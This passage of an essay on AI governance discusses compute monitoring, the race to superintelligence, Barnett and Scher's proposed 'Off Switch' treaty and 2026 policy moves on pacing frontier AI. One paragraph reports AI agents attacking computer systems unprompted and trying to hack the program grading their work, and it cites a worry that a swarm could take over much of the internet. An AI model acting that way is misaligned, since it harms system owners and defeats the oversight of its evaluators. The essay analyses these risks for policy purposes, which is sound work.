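- They can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation.
- They can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. This usually takes less than 1% of the original computation.

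Sixteen H100s could do 1% of DeepSeek-R1's original computation in about a month. Monitoring how people run models has the same weakness as monitoring training. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that as methods improve, highly capable models will need less computation to run, so a monitor designed for current models will miss later ones.

Once a dangerous model is cheap to run and openly available, all three policing tools largely fail. The police can no longer control the model, but they can still control the physical steps an attack requires, such as ordering DNA. Chip control, like differential development, can therefore delay the danger but may not last.

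### The race to build superintelligence

An AI system that helps a terrorist make a virus contributes to a Type-1 vulnerability, because it gives more people the means of mass destruction. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world case of a different kind, a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have an incentive to do something that could devastate civilization. Although nobody in this scenario wants a catastrophe, the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

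A leader who cares only about safety could still launch too soon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching now carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that more safety work would reduce it to 5%. If the leader waits, however, a rival may launch first, and that launch would carry a 40% chance of catastrophe. Waiting is then safer only if the leader is more than 57% confident that the rival will wait too. With three rivals who each have an independent 80% chance of waiting, the chance that all three will wait is only 51%, so the leader should still launch. Inspections can raise the leader's confidence that rivals will wait.

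A government that tracked every chip in its own territory could still race against other governments.

A defensive lead also helps less in a race between AI developers than it does against terrorists. Defenders can use a head start on terrorists to repair software or store respirators, but a developer that spends time on safety work uses up its lead over its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

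The danger may also come from the leader's own system, which defences against a rival don't address. In an incident this year involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

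The most relevant protective technology is alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If somebody published a cheap and reliable method, the leader could launch safely and would no longer face the choice Bostrom describes. Scher and colleagues doubt that researchers will find one in time, because they expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Amodei is more hopeful, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from how today's models misbehave, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Which view is right depends largely on whether small failures resemble the large ones that might follow.

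Better defences could make the race more dangerous. If one country seemed close to building an AI-based shield against all its rivals, the rivals might attack its data centres before it finished. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because they might undermine nuclear deterrence.

### The case for an off switch

Barnett and Scher argue that governments should prepare an "Off Switch", by which they mean the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They expect that the world will eventually need to use it, perhaps for decades. They compare this plan with three others and rate the risks of each:

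| Plan | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US government project to reach superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

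These ratings are judgements that depend heavily on Barnett and Scher's belief that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy would give the second and third plans much better ratings.

The third plan could rely on Buterin's idea of accelerating defence. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because powerful AI would eventually reach everyone, including terrorists whom no punishment can deter. Defensive technology would then have to work in every relevant domain, which they call a very strong requirement. Their main example is biological weapons, which they consider much easier to make than to defend against. Respirators and clean indoor air weaken that example, but only for airborne human diseases.

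The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Barnett and Scher accept that strict controls on the supply of dangerous technology would make a defensive strategy more workable, though governments would have to do more. Many supporters of better defences already want one such control, DNA screening.

Barnett and Scher see no such middle course for superintelligence. An agreement might in principle ban only misaligned AI, but they say nobody can reliably tell it from the rest. The draft treaty therefore limits the scale of training, a crude measure that inspectors can check.

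A treaty between the United States and China alone would also not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so they propose using trade benefits and sanctions to bring other countries into the treaty, and disrupting forbidden projects if necessary. They admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

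The bans on biological weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals offer limited encouragement, since Barnett and Scher acknowledge that AI is harder to give up. It will probably bring large economic and military benefits long before the point where they think progress has to stop.

### Who would control the switch

Many people fear that strong control over AI would concentrate power. Rulers with AI police and workers would need very few people's consent to rule, and a law that lets only a few approved projects build advanced AI could give that power to a small group.

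A halt that applied to everyone would be less dangerous than a monopoly, because nobody could legally build the strongest systems. Barnett and Scher argue that, of the ways to stop AI, a treaty with the same rules for all sides carries the least risk of authoritarian control. They contrast it with a halt imposed by one victorious country on all others. They rate a US project to become that country as carrying a high risk of both war and a lasting bad regime.

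Their reply is only partly convincing. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and keeps the number of decision-makers small so that the council can act quickly. Even if the rules were the same for everyone, these two governments would interpret them and have a say in when the ban ends. The end of the ban would be the most dangerous moment, because whoever is allowed to resume first could be the first to build superintelligence. Barnett and Scher suggest that a joint international project might build it slowly, but they leave most of the planning until after a halt begins.

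Barnett and Scher also rate the risk of a lasting bad regime as medium under both the off switch and private development with light regulation, so by their own account the case for the switch depends on its other benefits. Citing 2025 work by Davidson and others, they argue that leaving AI to many companies would not rule out tyranny, because someone could still use AI to seize power, for example through extortion.

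Designers could reduce the danger somewhat by limiting what inspectors see. A chip might report that it is running an existing model rather than training a new one, without revealing anyone's data. Barnett and Scher also suggest using AI monitors and wiping their memories after each check. These methods would protect privacy but would not stop the governments in charge from exempting themselves.

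### How far governments and companies have gone

The agreements so far are much weaker than preventive policing or global governance. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that ignores an auditor risks its reputation, but it can leave the accord without breaking the law.

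The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

Amodei has proposed going further. His September essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and resident evaluators, limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, and slow frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

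He would also keep restricting chip exports to China. These controls bind the companies that sell chips, so they don't require China's consent. But they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and if that industry succeeds, it would end the chip scarcity that both the controls and the draft treaty depend on.

The proposed law would bind leading American companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further features: states could mostly pass stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The law may not pass, however. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the administration, which prefers light regulation, could veto any AI bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes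 the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off policy, had already answered Amodei in September. Sacks told him to go ahead and slow down, since Anthropic was at the frontier and needed nobody's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

Sacks is right that one company can slow itself down, but his advice doesn't address the problem in Bostrom's footnote, that a careful leader who waits alone may lose the lead to somebody less careful. Companies may also need permission to slow down together, because competitors who agree to limit their progress could break competition law. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

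Other critics object that Amodei should not set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company could gain from rules that preserve its position, even if its concern is sincere. That is a good reason to have public officials write the limits and independent inspectors check them, rather than to reject limits altogether.

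The steps compare as follows:

| Step | Governance gap it would narrow | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Policing, through audits of AI companies | Nobody by law |
| US–China hotline | Global governance, slightly | It sets no limit on development |
| Chip export controls | Policing, by restricting who gets chips | Companies that sell the chips |
| Amodei's proposed law | Policing of AI companies | Leading US companies, if it passes |
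| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Both | Nobody until states join |

Anthropic has begun to follow Amodei's proposals voluntarily. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level of ability.

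On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits of the legal minimum would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research. But if the American lead is still about six months, waits of the legal minimum would use it up after two or three generations. A US law could provide the first few months of delay, but the rest would require an agreement that China also kept.
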